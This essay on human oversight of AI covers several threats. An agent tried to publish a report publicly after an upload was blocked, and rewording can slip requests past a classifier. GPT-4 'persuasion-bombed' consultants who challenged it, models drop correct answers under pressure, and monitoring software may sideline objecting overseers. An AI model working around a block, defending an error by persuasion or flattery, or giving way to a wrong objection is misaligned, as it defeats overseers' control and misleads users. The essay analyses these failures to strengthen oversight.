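People usually refuse an action because of its consequences. Someone who won't let an agent email a customer list wants the list to stay inside the company, and that purpose is defeated if the agent posts the list on a website instead. Agents do try such workarounds. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it.

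An agent can also get past a refusal by rewording its request. Suppose a reviewer correctly refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten, and the agent presents it in five different forms. If the reviewer judges each form independently, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software goes back to asking the user. In unattended runs, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push", until they lift them. It can lose these limits when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a permanent rule.

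A person's refusal deserves at least as much protection as a classifier's. After one, the agent should:

- stop the action and anything else that would have the same effect;
- ask whether the refusal covers this step, this method or the whole aim, and assume the whole aim until it gets an answer;
- continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer;
- submit any new route to the same end as a fresh request that mentions the earlier refusal.

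The software should also store the refusal outside the conversation. Interpreting the refusal as broadly as possible will sometimes delay harmless work, such as when the agent could have finished the task without the file the user wanted to protect. The user can correct that interpretation in a sentence, but cannot recall a customer list once it is public.

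## Questioning an AI system that argues back

An overseer who doubts a chat assistant's answer usually questions it in the same conversation. The reply comes from the system under review, so although the exchange feels like checking, it can persuade the overseer to drop a sound doubt as easily as a mistaken one.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to validate answers from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The consultants were analysing a fictional company's clothing brands and had to recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies, Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school. The consultants checked facts, exposed flaws or pushed back, according to Ferrazzi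 and Smith in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*.

When a consultant challenged its conclusion, GPT-4 typically responded first with more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. Under further questioning, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendliness. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A summary of their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Validating LLM Output?*, warns that the volume of unrequested data could lead users to override their expert judgement.

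Accounts of the study disagree about its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* gives the same number for a companion study of how the firm's consultants used GPT-4 on what looks like the same task. The 72 are probably the people among the 244 who tried to validate an answer, although neither of Walsh's articles confirms this. The number of prompts fits this explanation less well. In Fortune (2026), the researchers put the total for all 244 at nearly 5,000 interactions. If 72 people had sent 4,339 of them, the other 172 would have sent fewer than four each, so 4,339 may be the count for a larger group.

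Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, puts the number of challenges at 132. If that is right and 72 people made them, each person made fewer than two on average, which is weak evidence for a pattern that unfolds over several rounds.

The study provides stronger evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how the replies affected people. Randazzo told Walsh that users end up persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but the article doesn't report how many consultants gave in, or how many of those had been right to object. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the model is dated and that the task may have no correct answer. Downes adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. However, the researchers scored the companion study's memos on whether the recommendation was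 correct, so they at least had an answer in mind.

In the companion study, about 60% of consultants worked in constant back-and-forth with GPT-4, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes resisting it. Another 14% asked it narrow questions and kept control of the analysis, and their recommendations were the most accurate. Asking narrow questions may therefore be safer, but the consultants chose their own way of working, and those who asked narrow questions may have known more about the subject.

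### Replies aimed at the person who doubts

Suppose an assistant recommends a brand because its sales grew by 12% a year, and a consultant doubts the figure. The company's data show sales rising from $40 million to $50 million over three years, which is 7.7% a year. The assistant could settle the doubt by redoing the calculation. If it instead adds figures on the size of the market, apologises for any confusion and praises the question, it does nothing to support the 12%, though the consultant may be less inclined to pursue the doubt. The assistant is then treating the doubt as an obstacle to getting its answer accepted, and trying to change the consultant's confidence instead of addressing the disputed claim.

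This can happen without intent. Lifshitz told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are built for "adoption and stickiness", but the study examined the model's replies and cannot show which part of the training produced them.

Some replies imply that the questioner is at fault. In one that Walsh quotes, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then added, "it seems you did not provide any financial data". This may have been true, since a consultant could have had the data on file without pasting it into the chat. The consultant could check by scrolling up. But if it was true, GPT-4 had produced a financial analysis without the company's financial data, which is a reason to trust the analysis less.

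The tactics Walsh lists do not include telling a consultant to rest or to seek professional help, so the study is not evidence that assistants treat users who keep disagreeing as unwell.

### Why people give in

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its position as fixed. An overseer who thinks the same may drop a good objection after one reply because pressing it seems pointless.

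The speed and volume of an AI system's replies also make it harder to argue with. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even against experts who had chosen the issue and researched it in advance. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The consultants who challenged GPT-4 were also first met with a great deal of material, very quickly. Asking the assistant for one sentence and one source that the overseer can open would remove much of that advantage, although these studies did not test this defence.

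The AI in these experiments had the job of persuading someone, which is different from being asked to check its own work. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. That essay is mainly about politics, but a consultant whose name is on the memo may also be harder to persuade than a volunteer discussing exercise.

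An AI system can also be persuasive when it is wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, so an overseer's feeling that an exchange was helpful is poor evidence that the answer was correct.

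### Models that give way to a mistaken objection

An assistant can also fail by agreeing too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models abandoned an answer after a user's rebuttal. When the user sounded sure but gave little argument, models changed their answer 84.5% of the time, and the changes included both corrections and new errors. One open model, Llama 3.3 70B, changed 93.9% of its answers when the user only asked whether it was sure. In examples from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave up correct answers for false ones after a few persuasive messages. The researchers confirmed each change by repeating the original question.

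Ferrazzi and Smith cite Anthropic research that suggests one cause is training on people's ratings, which can reward agreement because raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true.

An overseer may take a retraction as proof that the doubt was right. How much it proves depends on how often the model also retracts correct answers. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is wrong, after the model retracts it = odds before × (share of wrong answers it retracts / share of right answers it retracts)

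If the model retracts right and wrong answers equally often, the last term is 1 and a retraction carries no information about whether the answer was right. The same is true of a defense from a model that defends every answer.

The figures in *Challenging the Evaluator* for one small OpenAI model show this in practice. Of the three conditions, the table uses the two in which the model changed its answers least and most. The last two rows apply the model's rates to the reviewer in the earlier worked example, whose doubts were right 11% of the time.

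| | Model changed least | Model changed most |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it changed | 33% | 79% |
| Right answers it changed | 16% | 61% |
| Chance the doubt is right if the model gives way | 20% | 14% |
| Chance the doubt is right if the model holds firm | 9% | 6% |

The model's reaction is weak evidence of whether its original answer was correct, and even an answer it retracts is probably correct. The rates come from test questions and would differ in real work, so the last two rows are only an illustration.

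### Testing the assistant people actually use

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and most of the other models in the rebuttal tests are small or dated, so their results are a poor guide to how a current model will answer a challenge. Newer models can also behave differently from one another. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, and telling a model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting them. Costello and colleagues tested deliberate misinformation, so this doesn't show that the same instruction would stop an assistant from defending an unintentional mistake.

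An organisation can test its own assistant instead. It collects 50 answers it knows are right and 50 it knows are wrong, raises the same objection to each in a fresh conversation, and counts how often the assistant changes its answer in each group. With 50 answers per group, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to identify an assistant that nearly always changes its answer or nearly always keeps it. The organisation needs to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

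An auditor can also check logs of ordinary conversations for the signs Ferrazzi and Smith suggest: replies that grow longer or more confident after a challenge, keep returning to the same conclusion, or offer reassurance just when the user objects. The auditor should read a sample before judging the replies, because there is good reason to repeat a correct conclusion, and a fair explanation is often longer than the first answer.

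### Checking outside the conversation

Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, and *Challenging the Evaluator* advises users who want to correct a model to pose the question as an evaluation task in a new session. An overseer can combine these steps for any answer that matters. Nobody has tested the combination, but each step removes a way for the assistant's reply to replace the original question.

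1. Write down the doubt before replying to the assistant. One sentence is enough, such as "The 12% growth figure looks too high for these sales." (Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer at all is a separate safeguard.)
2. Decide what would settle it, and who decides if nothing does. The consultant might write that the recommendation fails if growth calculated from the company's accounts is below 10%. After a long and fluent reply, it is easy to accept a weaker standard without noticing.
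3. Go to evidence that the assistant did not produce. This could be the sales data, the patient, the text of a court ruling or the result of running the code. The assistant's summary of a source does not count.
4. Ask for evidence against the answer, in a new session. The overseer gives both figures without revealing which one came from the assistant or which one they favour, so that the model has no user to please and no earlier reply to defend.
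5. If the doubt remains, pass it to a separate reviewer, along with the output and the source material. Leave out the argument with the assistant, or the reviewer will face the same flood of information.
6. Record what settled the doubt, including when the assistant was right.

An overseer who feels vaguely uneasy may be unable to complete the second step. They can still write down which part of the output made them uneasy and give that note to someone who knows the subject better.

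As with any pause, how far to take the procedure depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Working out one growth rate takes a minute. Sending a contract to a second lawyer may cost hundreds of dollars, which makes sense for a merger but probably not for a routine order.

It sometimes makes sense for the overseer to question the assistant in the original conversation. The assistant may have misread an instruction, or it may be able to name the page where a figure appears. Its reply is useful for locating evidence, which the overseer then checks.

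### A second AI as judge

The consultant study recommends "judge agents", separate AI systems that run alongside another system and criticise its output. A judge agent doesn't tire and has no earlier answer of its own to defend. In an organisation that produces thousands of outputs a day, it may be the only reviewer that can read them all.

However, the judge's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and two copies of the same model very probably do. If the sales data contain an error, a judge working from the same file will confirm the wrong growth rate. Persuasive wording can also shift the scores judges give, as *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found.

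The judge should therefore receive the claim and the source documents without the assistant's defence of its answer. Choosing a judge from a different supplier than the assistant's reduces the risk that both make the same errors, but does not remove it. The organisation can test the judge on cases with planted errors and on clean cases, as it would test a human reviewer. If the judge and the assistant disagree about the 12%, checking the accounts is quicker than asking a third model to break the tie, and it gives the actual growth rate.

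## Deciding whether to send a doubting employee for a fitness examination

When an overseer has checked an AI system's answer against outside evidence and still objects, a manager can avoid deciding whether the objection is right by questioning the overseer's health. Employers have done this to pilots and civil servants. The well-documented cases do not involve people supervising AI systems, so the risk to AI overseers is an inference from these older settings.

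### Why some jobs need the examination

An employer orders a fitness-for-duty examination to find out whether a person can do the job safely. A wellness referral is milder. The employer sends the person to counselling or occupational health, or tells them to rest, nominally as support. Employers sometimes need these measures because a surgeon who drinks or a pilot who is losing their sight can kill people, and may be the last to admit that anything is wrong.

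In May 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a committee of psychiatrists, officials, airlines and pilots' organisations on the mental fitness of pilots. The FAA was responding to the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014 and the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 in March 2015, when the plane's co-pilot deliberately flew it into a mountain and killed all 150 people on board.

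The FAA's *Pilot Fitness Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report* (2015) advised against routine psychological testing because the committee found no convincing data that it would help. The report says the best strategy is to encourage pilots to report their own mental health problems, with support from other pilots and a promise of confidentiality. Many don't, because they believe that any mental illness will end their career, and even a short disqualification can be expensive. An airline that uses psychiatric examinations against critics therefore probably teaches its pilots to hide their symptoms as well as their objections.

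The committee also found that most people are bad at recognising mental illness. In the studies it reviewed, between 39% and 72% of people recognised depression from a typical description. A manager's sense that someone "seems unstable" is weaker evidence than the judgement of the doctors who certify pilots, and even they may have had as little as three weeks of psychiatry at medical school and two hours in their basic FAA training, with one of those hours entirely on substance abuse.

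### Karlene Petitt's safety report

Karlene Petitt was a first officer at Delta Air Lines who had been flying for almost 40 years and was studying for a doctorate in aviation safety. On 28 January 2016 she gave two executives, Steve Dickson and Jim Graham, a 43-page report. In it she alleged, among other things, that pilots flew while fatigued, that simulator training was inadequate and that someone had falsified training records. On 17 March Graham referred her for a mental health evaluation under Section 15 of the pilots' contract, and five days later Delta took her off flying duty. Scott Morris, the administrative law judge in her case, set out this sequence in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020). Some press accounts give other dates and page counts.

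Delta said the reason was an interview on 8 March, when a human resources manager spent three hours with Petitt at a hotel. The manager normally handled equal-opportunity complaints and had no flying experience. The manager reported that Petitt was tearful, feared that someone would harm her and had given her documents to her mother for safekeeping. Morris believed Petitt, who said that her eyes had watered briefly, that the threat she described was to her career, and that her mother proofreads most of what she writes.

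Graham had in any case suggested the examination four months before the interview. On 3 November 2015, Petitt had sent an email that raised safety concerns and asked for a meeting. Six days later, Graham told a colleague that they should "consider whether a Section 15 is appropriate". Graham reasoned that someone who could not accept management's explanations might also make bad decisions in the air. A week after that, Graham wrote that Petitt could be a candidate for the examination "if she continues to see herself as the victim". When Petitt mentioned that month that she planned to submit a report, her union representative advised against it because managers might use Section 15 against her.

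The contract put Delta's director of health services in charge of the process, but Morris found that a company labour lawyer in effect chose the psychiatrist. Before the referral, Delta staff told the psychiatrist that Petitt had memory problems, because she kept raising matters they thought they had settled. The psychiatrist later said the "memory issues" included wearing her uniform at public talks and a 2011 letter about social media. Delta then sent a 14-section binder that included her safety report, her emails to two chief executives and her blog, but no medical records. The lawyer and a chief pilot flew to Chicago and spent a whole day reviewing it with the psychiatrist.

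The psychiatrist interviewed Petitt three times and in December 2016 produced a 366-page report that diagnosed bipolar disorder, which bars a pilot from holding any medical certificate. The psychiatrist treated her writing on safety culture as a sign of grandiosity, on the ground that she inflated her expertise. Yet on 26 July, between the second and third interviews, the FAA had informed Delta that one of her complaints was correct. Claims Journal (2022) reports that Delta was not counting the time pilots spent flying as passengers to their assignments towards their maximum working day, and that it changed the policy. That does not prove the other complaints in her report, but it casts some doubt on a diagnosis that rested partly on her overestimating what she knew.

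In February 2017, a panel of doctors at the Mayo Clinic found that the pilot had no psychiatric disorder. A neutral examiner chosen by both sides' doctors reached the same conclusion in September, and Delta returned her to flying after about 21 months.

Delta did not report the diagnosis to the FAA until the summer of 2017, after the Mayo doctors had rejected it and the FAA had renewed Petitt's medical certificate. Delta argued that the contract kept the FAA out to protect pilots. But if Delta believed the diagnosis, it had left a dangerously ill pilot free to fly for anyone else for months. Morris called Delta's position "appalling" and treated the timing as evidence of its motive.

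### The ruling, the money and Delta's position

The federal agency that first looked at Petitt's complaint dismissed it in 2018 for lack of evidence. After nine days of hearings, Morris ruled on 21 December 2020 that Delta had retaliated against her. Morris wrote that it was improper "to weaponize this process for the purposes of obtaining blind compliance" by pilots, but also called the process "a valuable and needed tool" when an airline uses it properly. Morris awarded Petitt $500,000 for distress and damage to her reputation, plus either $52,522 or the return of the holiday she had used to avoid going on disability pay.

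In March 2022 the department's review board upheld the finding of retaliation but cancelled the $500,000 award, because the evidence of severe distress was too thin, and sent the question back to Morris. The board also held that whether a Section 15 mental health referral counts as an action against the employee depends on the facts, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Labor. Morris had treated every such referral as one. Relevant facts include how long the investigation lasted, whether it was routine, and whether the employer treated similar employees who had not complained in the same way.

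Delta petitioned a federal appeals court in May 2022. In June, Morris ordered the company to send the 2020 ruling to its pilots within 30 days, rejecting the argument that this would damage its reputation with its staff. "Actions dictate consequences," Morris wrote in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Order Granting Complainant's Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* (2022). The two sides settled that October on confidential terms. Petitt's lawyers described them as "consistent with" the 2020 ruling, and some reports put the sum at $500,000, but neither side has confirmed that figure.

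Delta has never accepted that it retaliated. In 2020 it said it had taken Petitt's concerns seriously and investigated them carefully, according to the Star Tribune's *Labor Dept. judge rules Delta retaliated against whistleblower pilot*. AVweb's *Delta Abandons Appeal of Pilot Suspension Award* reports that Delta called the settlement a "business decision" and said its fitness testing "works". Flying's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports that Dickson, who later ran the FAA, maintained that Petitt's statements and behaviour "raised legitimate questions about her fitness to fly".

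Delta's most serious argument was about Germanwings. The company asked what people would have said if Graham had ignored its own doctor and Petitt had then crashed an airliner. A manager who receives a medical warning about a pilot has to act on it. But Graham had proposed the examination before any doctor was involved, and no witness found fault with Petitt's flying.

The director of health services, a doctor, met Petitt in April 2016, saw no sign of mental illness, and told her the whole thing might turn out to be a misunderstanding. The doctor let the process continue anyway, fearing "a smoking hole" and the blame for it. Stopping the process, like overriding a machine, would have been a visible personal decision, while continuing only meant following the procedure. That difference can keep a doubtful referral going even when the people handling it mean no harm.

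### Civil servants, soldiers and doctors

Federal employees faced this problem decades earlier. *Extent of Use and Application of Fitness-for-Duty Examinations by Federal Agencies* (1977), a report from what is now the Government Accountability Office, covers 2,518 cases since July 1973 in which 32 agencies and the Postal Service had asked employees to take such examinations. The figure doesn't show how many requests were improper, and many of the employees may well have been ill. In 1978 a House subcommittee reported that agencies had used psychiatric examinations to retaliate against employees and push them into retirement.

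The government later limited this power. Under current federal personnel rules, an agency can order a psychiatric examination only when a general medical examination has found no physical explanation for behaviour that may affect safe and efficient work, or when the job has medical standards that call for one. In 1994 Congress added "a decision to order psychiatric testing or examination" to the list of personnel actions in section 2302 of title 5 of the US Code. Most federal employees can therefore challenge the order itself as a reprisal, as they could a demotion, without waiting for a diagnosis or dismissal.

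In 1992 Congress told the Pentagon to protect service members from commanders who order mental health evaluations as punishment. The resulting rules required commanders to consult a mental health professional first and, except in emergencies, to give the member written reasons and time to get advice. The law that replaced this in 2011 still forbids using such referrals against whistleblowers, but it also directs the services to reduce the stigma of mental health care. These aims conflict, because the formalities that make a referral harder to misuse, such as a notice of legal rights, also make it look like an accusation.

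A Mayo Clinic doctor in Petitt's case, who had worked in the Air Force, recognised the pattern. In a comment quoted in the U.S. Department of Labor decision, the doctor wrote that commanders would request a medical evaluation as a way to remove someone from a crew without going through the administrative process. Sometimes the request made sense, for instance when a pilot had developed a fear of flying. At other times the problem was one of "fit", and women were often the target. This is one doctor's recollection and does not show how often it happened.

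In medicine the dispute is about the word "disruptive". In 2008 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, called for codes of conduct against disruptive behaviour, because staff who fear a senior doctor's temper keep quiet about dangers to patients. Critics replied that a hospital could also call a doctor disruptive for complaining about unsafe care. The American Medical Association's ethics guidance accordingly does not count good-faith criticism that aims to improve patient care as disruptive, and the Joint Commission later replaced the word with "behaviors that undermine a culture of safety". Both concerns are valid. A hospital that never acts against a surgeon who screams at nurses also fails to protect dissent, because the screaming suppresses their objections.

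State programmes that assess doctors for addiction or illness have drawn a related complaint. In 2014 North Carolina's auditor found no proven abuse by the state's programme, but concluded that abuse could go undetected because doctors had no effective way to dispute an evaluation.

### Why it works against a dissenter

Referring an employee for a fitness examination shifts attention from the employee's objection to the employee's health. Before March 2016, Delta's managers had to say whether their pilots were too tired to fly. Afterwards, Petitt had to spend her time on the question of whether she was ill, which could end her career. This shift can happen without anyone formally rejecting the objection. Delta still invited Petitt to present her safety ideas to its managers, and she did so on 27 April 2016, the same day the director of health services interviewed her about her mental health.

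Sending an employee for a fitness examination also looks like care. Few colleagues will protest when a company asks a doctor to see someone who may be unwell, and an employee who refuses seems to have something to hide. Pay usually continues, so the employer can say it has punished nobody. Wellness referrals look even more caring. Telling an overseer to "take a few days, you've been under a lot of pressure" may be sincere and sensible, but if the disputed action goes ahead while they rest, the effect is the same as overruling them.

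Once the examination begins, the examiner can treat protest as evidence of illness. They may interpret repeating an unanswered question as a memory problem, confidence as grandiosity, and fear of retaliation as paranoia. But a healthy person whose concern nobody has answered will also repeat it, often with some emotion. Because healthy and ill people both react this way, the examiner can't use the reaction to tell them apart, just as a user can't tell whether an assistant's answer is right from its defense of that answer if it defends right and wrong answers equally.

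An example with invented numbers shows how much the reason for a referral matters. Suppose an examination finds 90% of impaired people and 5% of healthy people unfit. If an employer refers people for things like slurred speech or repeated blackouts, 30% of them might be impaired. If it refers people because they object, and objectors are no sicker than anyone else, perhaps 1% are impaired.

| Out of 1,000 referrals | For observed behaviour | For objecting |
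|---|---|---|
| Impaired, found unfit | 270 | 9 |
| Healthy, found unfit | 35 | about 50 |
| Chance that a finding of "unfit" is right | 89% | 15% |
| The same, if a second examiner agrees | 99% | 77% |

The doctor is equally accurate in both columns, but when the employer sends objectors, most of the people the doctor finds unfit are healthy. A second examination corrects many of these errors if the two examiners make their mistakes independently. It corrects far fewer if the employer gives both examiners the same file about a difficult employee.

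### A procedure for telling impairment from dissent

The procedure below draws on the failures in Petitt's case and on the federal and military limits. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, in AI-managed work or elsewhere.

1. Give the objection its own track. Before anyone discusses the person's health, someone who understands the subject takes on the claim, with a deadline for a written answer. The work on it continues even if the person goes on leave or turns out to be ill, and if the disputed action could do serious harm, it waits.

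2. Write down behaviour that is independent of the objection. The record should say what people saw and when, such as falling asleep at the desk or getting lost in a familiar task, and leave diagnoses out. The manager then covers up every line about the objection and asks whether the rest would justify referring an employee who had never complained. Slow reviews and frequent questions don't count, because they are part of an overseer's job, and nor does an automated fitness score by itself.

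3. Let someone decide whom the objection does not name. Graham ran the department that Petitt's report criticised. In AI-managed work, this rule should also exclude whoever bought the system and anyone whose targets depend on its output. The company's lawyers can advise on the rules but should not choose the doctor.

4. Give the employee a written reason that relates to the job, and hear their reply before deciding. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act already requires medical examinations of current employees to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Petitt first saw the account of her hotel interview in January 2017, ten months after it had set off the referral. By then it was too late to look for witnesses at the front desk or security footage of the lobby, as she said she would have done.

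5. Use an independent examiner with a narrow question. The employer and staff representatives can agree on a list of examiners before any dispute arises. The question should be whether the person can safely do certain named tasks. The employee should get a copy of everything the employer sends to the examiner.

6. Pay for a second opinion, and set a time limit. Delta's contract did let pilots consult their own doctor, at their own expense, and gave a neutral third doctor the final say. Those safeguards did eventually clear Petitt, and any employer would do well to copy them. But a process that takes 21 months punishes even the people it clears, so the employer should set deadlines in weeks and protect pay, leave and seniority in the meantime.

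In an emergency, such as when an overseer appears to be drunk or is having a seizure, whoever is in charge should relieve them at once, on full pay and for that shift only. Another overseer then takes over the open objections. The formal steps can wait until the next day, and the relieved overseer returns to work unless those steps reveal a reason not to.

A wellness referral doesn't need most of this procedure if the overseer can decline it without consequences, the counsellor reports nothing to the manager, and the objection stays open. If any of those conditions fails, the employer is in effect ordering an examination and should follow the full procedure.

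An auditor will rarely have enough referrals for statistics. Delta's director of health services had been involved in about two dozen Section 15 cases since 1998, most of them apparently concerning drugs or alcohol. An auditor will learn more by reading every file to find when someone first suggested an examination, then looking at what the employee had said in the weeks before. In Petitt's case, an auditor doing this would have found Graham's email of 9 November 2015.

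### A reviewer who is impaired and right

Suppose a pharmacist reviews doses that an AI system recommends. At four in the morning, the system proposes 1,800 milligrams of paracetamol for a 12-kilogram child, and the pharmacist objects that this is ten times too much. The pharmacist is also slurring words and has mislabelled two unrelated orders in the past hour. The supervisor, who chose the AI system and has a long queue of orders, wants to send the pharmacist home and release the queue.

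The objection is checked first, because a child may be about to get the wrong dose. The order is held while another pharmacist calculates the dose. At the usual dose of about 15 milligrams per kilogram, the child should get 180 milligrams, so the objection is correct. The check takes a minute and doesn't require knowing whether the first pharmacist is sober.

The slurred speech and the wrong labels would justify action even if the pharmacist had agreed with the AI all night. A manager from another department therefore takes the pharmacist off duty and records those two reasons and nothing about the paracetamol. The pharmacist needs medical attention before anyone discusses alcohol, since a stroke or low blood sugar can also cause slurred speech.

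Whether the pharmacist was right about the dose and whether the pharmacist was fit to work are separate questions. The pharmacist was right about the dose but still cannot go back to work that night, and a positive alcohol test the next morning would not make 1,800 milligrams safe. The objection should also be entered in the pharmacist's record as correct, whatever happens about the drinking.

If a pharmacist may have been impaired, a colleague should recheck the orders they approved that shift before the ones they stopped, starting with the drugs that do the most harm at the wrong dose. A stopped order has done no harm beyond the delay, but one approved by a confused person may already be on its way to a patient. This is the step the supervisor is most likely to get wrong, because it is tempting to discount everything an impaired reviewer stopped and keep everything they approved.

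Under the rule about independent behaviour, an employer may miss an illness that shows only in the complaint. If the pharmacist says that a dose is wrong and that the system is choosing doses to send them personal messages, an employer that refuses to consider anything in the objection will miss a sign of psychosis. Another pharmacist can check whether the dose is wrong. The belief about messages is not a claim about the dose, so a manager can reasonably count it as behaviour and ask a clinician about it.

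Fear of retaliation is harder to classify, because it may be well founded. Morris wrote that even if Petitt had shown some paranoia in the interview, "some paranoia was not unreasonable" in a pilot who had reported a large airline's safety practices. Before treating the fear as a symptom, whoever decides on the referral should find out whether anyone has threatened the employee, starting with the managers' emails.

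## Limiting software that scores the overseer's fitness

Operator-state monitoring software estimates a person's fatigue, workload or capacity from behaviour or body signals. It can judge someone's fitness every few seconds, without a doctor, and immediately give them fewer decisions to make, whereas a manager who sends a doubting employee to a psychiatrist leaves a trail of emails. Most of the evidence on this software comes from laboratories and simulations, so the danger that it will sideline overseers who object is inferred from how the methods work.

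### How a score shifts control

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes the usual design as a loop with two parts. An estimator uses performance, body signals or the operator's own reports to measure how much mental capacity the operator has to spare. An allocator compares that capacity with the demands of incoming tasks and sets how many the operator gets. In air traffic control, for example, recordings of a controller's brain activity can trigger extra automation when the workload gets too high, which can make demanding periods much easier.

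Engineers typically train software to infer a state such as "incapable" by recording volunteers' heart rate, breathing and eye movements while they do easy and hard versions of a task. A classifier learns which combinations of signals go with the hard version or with poor results. During real work, it compares the operator's signals with those patterns and produces a probability. The designer chooses the threshold at which the label changes. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify mental workload, and describes a broader "operator functional state" that can have as few as two values, capable and incapable. But a racing pulse and a fixed gaze may mean that the operator is overloaded, or that they have just noticed something alarming.

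*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines this kind of monitoring in teams where a person supervises a swarm of drones, for instance in a search for disaster survivors. When the software classifies the operator as overloaded, it shifts tasks to the swarm. The operator often can't see why this happened or how the software interpreted their body's responses.

An operator might pause over a faint heat signature that the swarm has marked as debris. If their gaze lingers, their pulse rises and the queue grows, the software could classify the pause as overload and let the swarm close the item. Nobody would have overruled the operator, and the log might show only a routine workload adjustment.

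Longo also expects that organisations will collect data to support operators, then gradually start using it to decide on promotion, discipline and who is fit to work. Employees can't easily refuse the monitoring, because their employer is asking for it. Models trained on data from neurotypical people may misread operators whose attention or senses work differently, which could reduce those operators' control or lead to an adverse fitness judgement. In this literature review, Longo presents these problems as foreseeable, not as something a particular organisation has done.

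### Sending cases away from a tired expert

In a branch of machine learning called learning to defer, a system decides whether to answer each case itself or pass it to a human expert. In principle, it passes a case on when the expert is more likely to be right. Most of these methods assume that the expert's accuracy never changes.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has handled in a session. Cases that the AI handles add nothing to the count, and it returns to zero only at the next session. The simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, and then declines along the curve

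accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

where n is the number of cases handled, m is the point of steepest decline and k sets how steep it is. With one set of the paper's values and a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. When the expert errs, the simulation picks one of the wrong labels at random. FALCON learns by trial and error to save the expert for cases where a person helps most, and to send more to the AI as the count rises, within a set budget of human decisions.

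Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections, using a score that averages accuracy over every possible split of the work between person and AI. FALCON beat the next best method by 0.9 to 3 points. Its lead grew to 4 or 5 points when fatigue cut the simulated expert's accuracy from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

Zhang and colleagues assumed the fatigue curves in these tests, taking their shape from psychology research and drawing the numbers from ranges they chose. They made one check against a measured decline, from a study in which radiologists' rate of correctly recalling patients after a mammogram fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still outperformed the alternatives, but the experts were simulated and the images were slides of colon tissue rather than mammograms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people tire differently and that FALCON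 treats every case as equally tiring.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, came closer to real behaviour by replaying the answers of three people who had labelled small photographs. They compared a system that allowed for changes in each person's accuracy with one that did not. The first system's gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers per person the smallest could be due to chance. Their test on chest X-rays was less realistic because they took the pattern of decline from a study of radiologists' working weeks but exaggerated it so that differences between the methods would show.

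Neither method used body signals. FALCON needs only a count of cases. When Mou and colleagues withheld all live information about whether the simulated annotators were getting answers right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because the system could infer most of what it needed from the usual pattern over a session. Live information mattered more when an annotator departed from their usual pattern. An employer who knows the usual pattern can also shorten sessions and add breaks, without scoring anyone minute by minute.

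Both methods also decide which cases the expert sees. If the software sends a case to the AI because the expert is probably tired, the expert never gets the chance to object.

### When it makes sense to go ahead over an objection

The off-switch game, the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's decision, shows why a system's estimate of the overseer matters so much. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the overseer makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting for the overseer is worth

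0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

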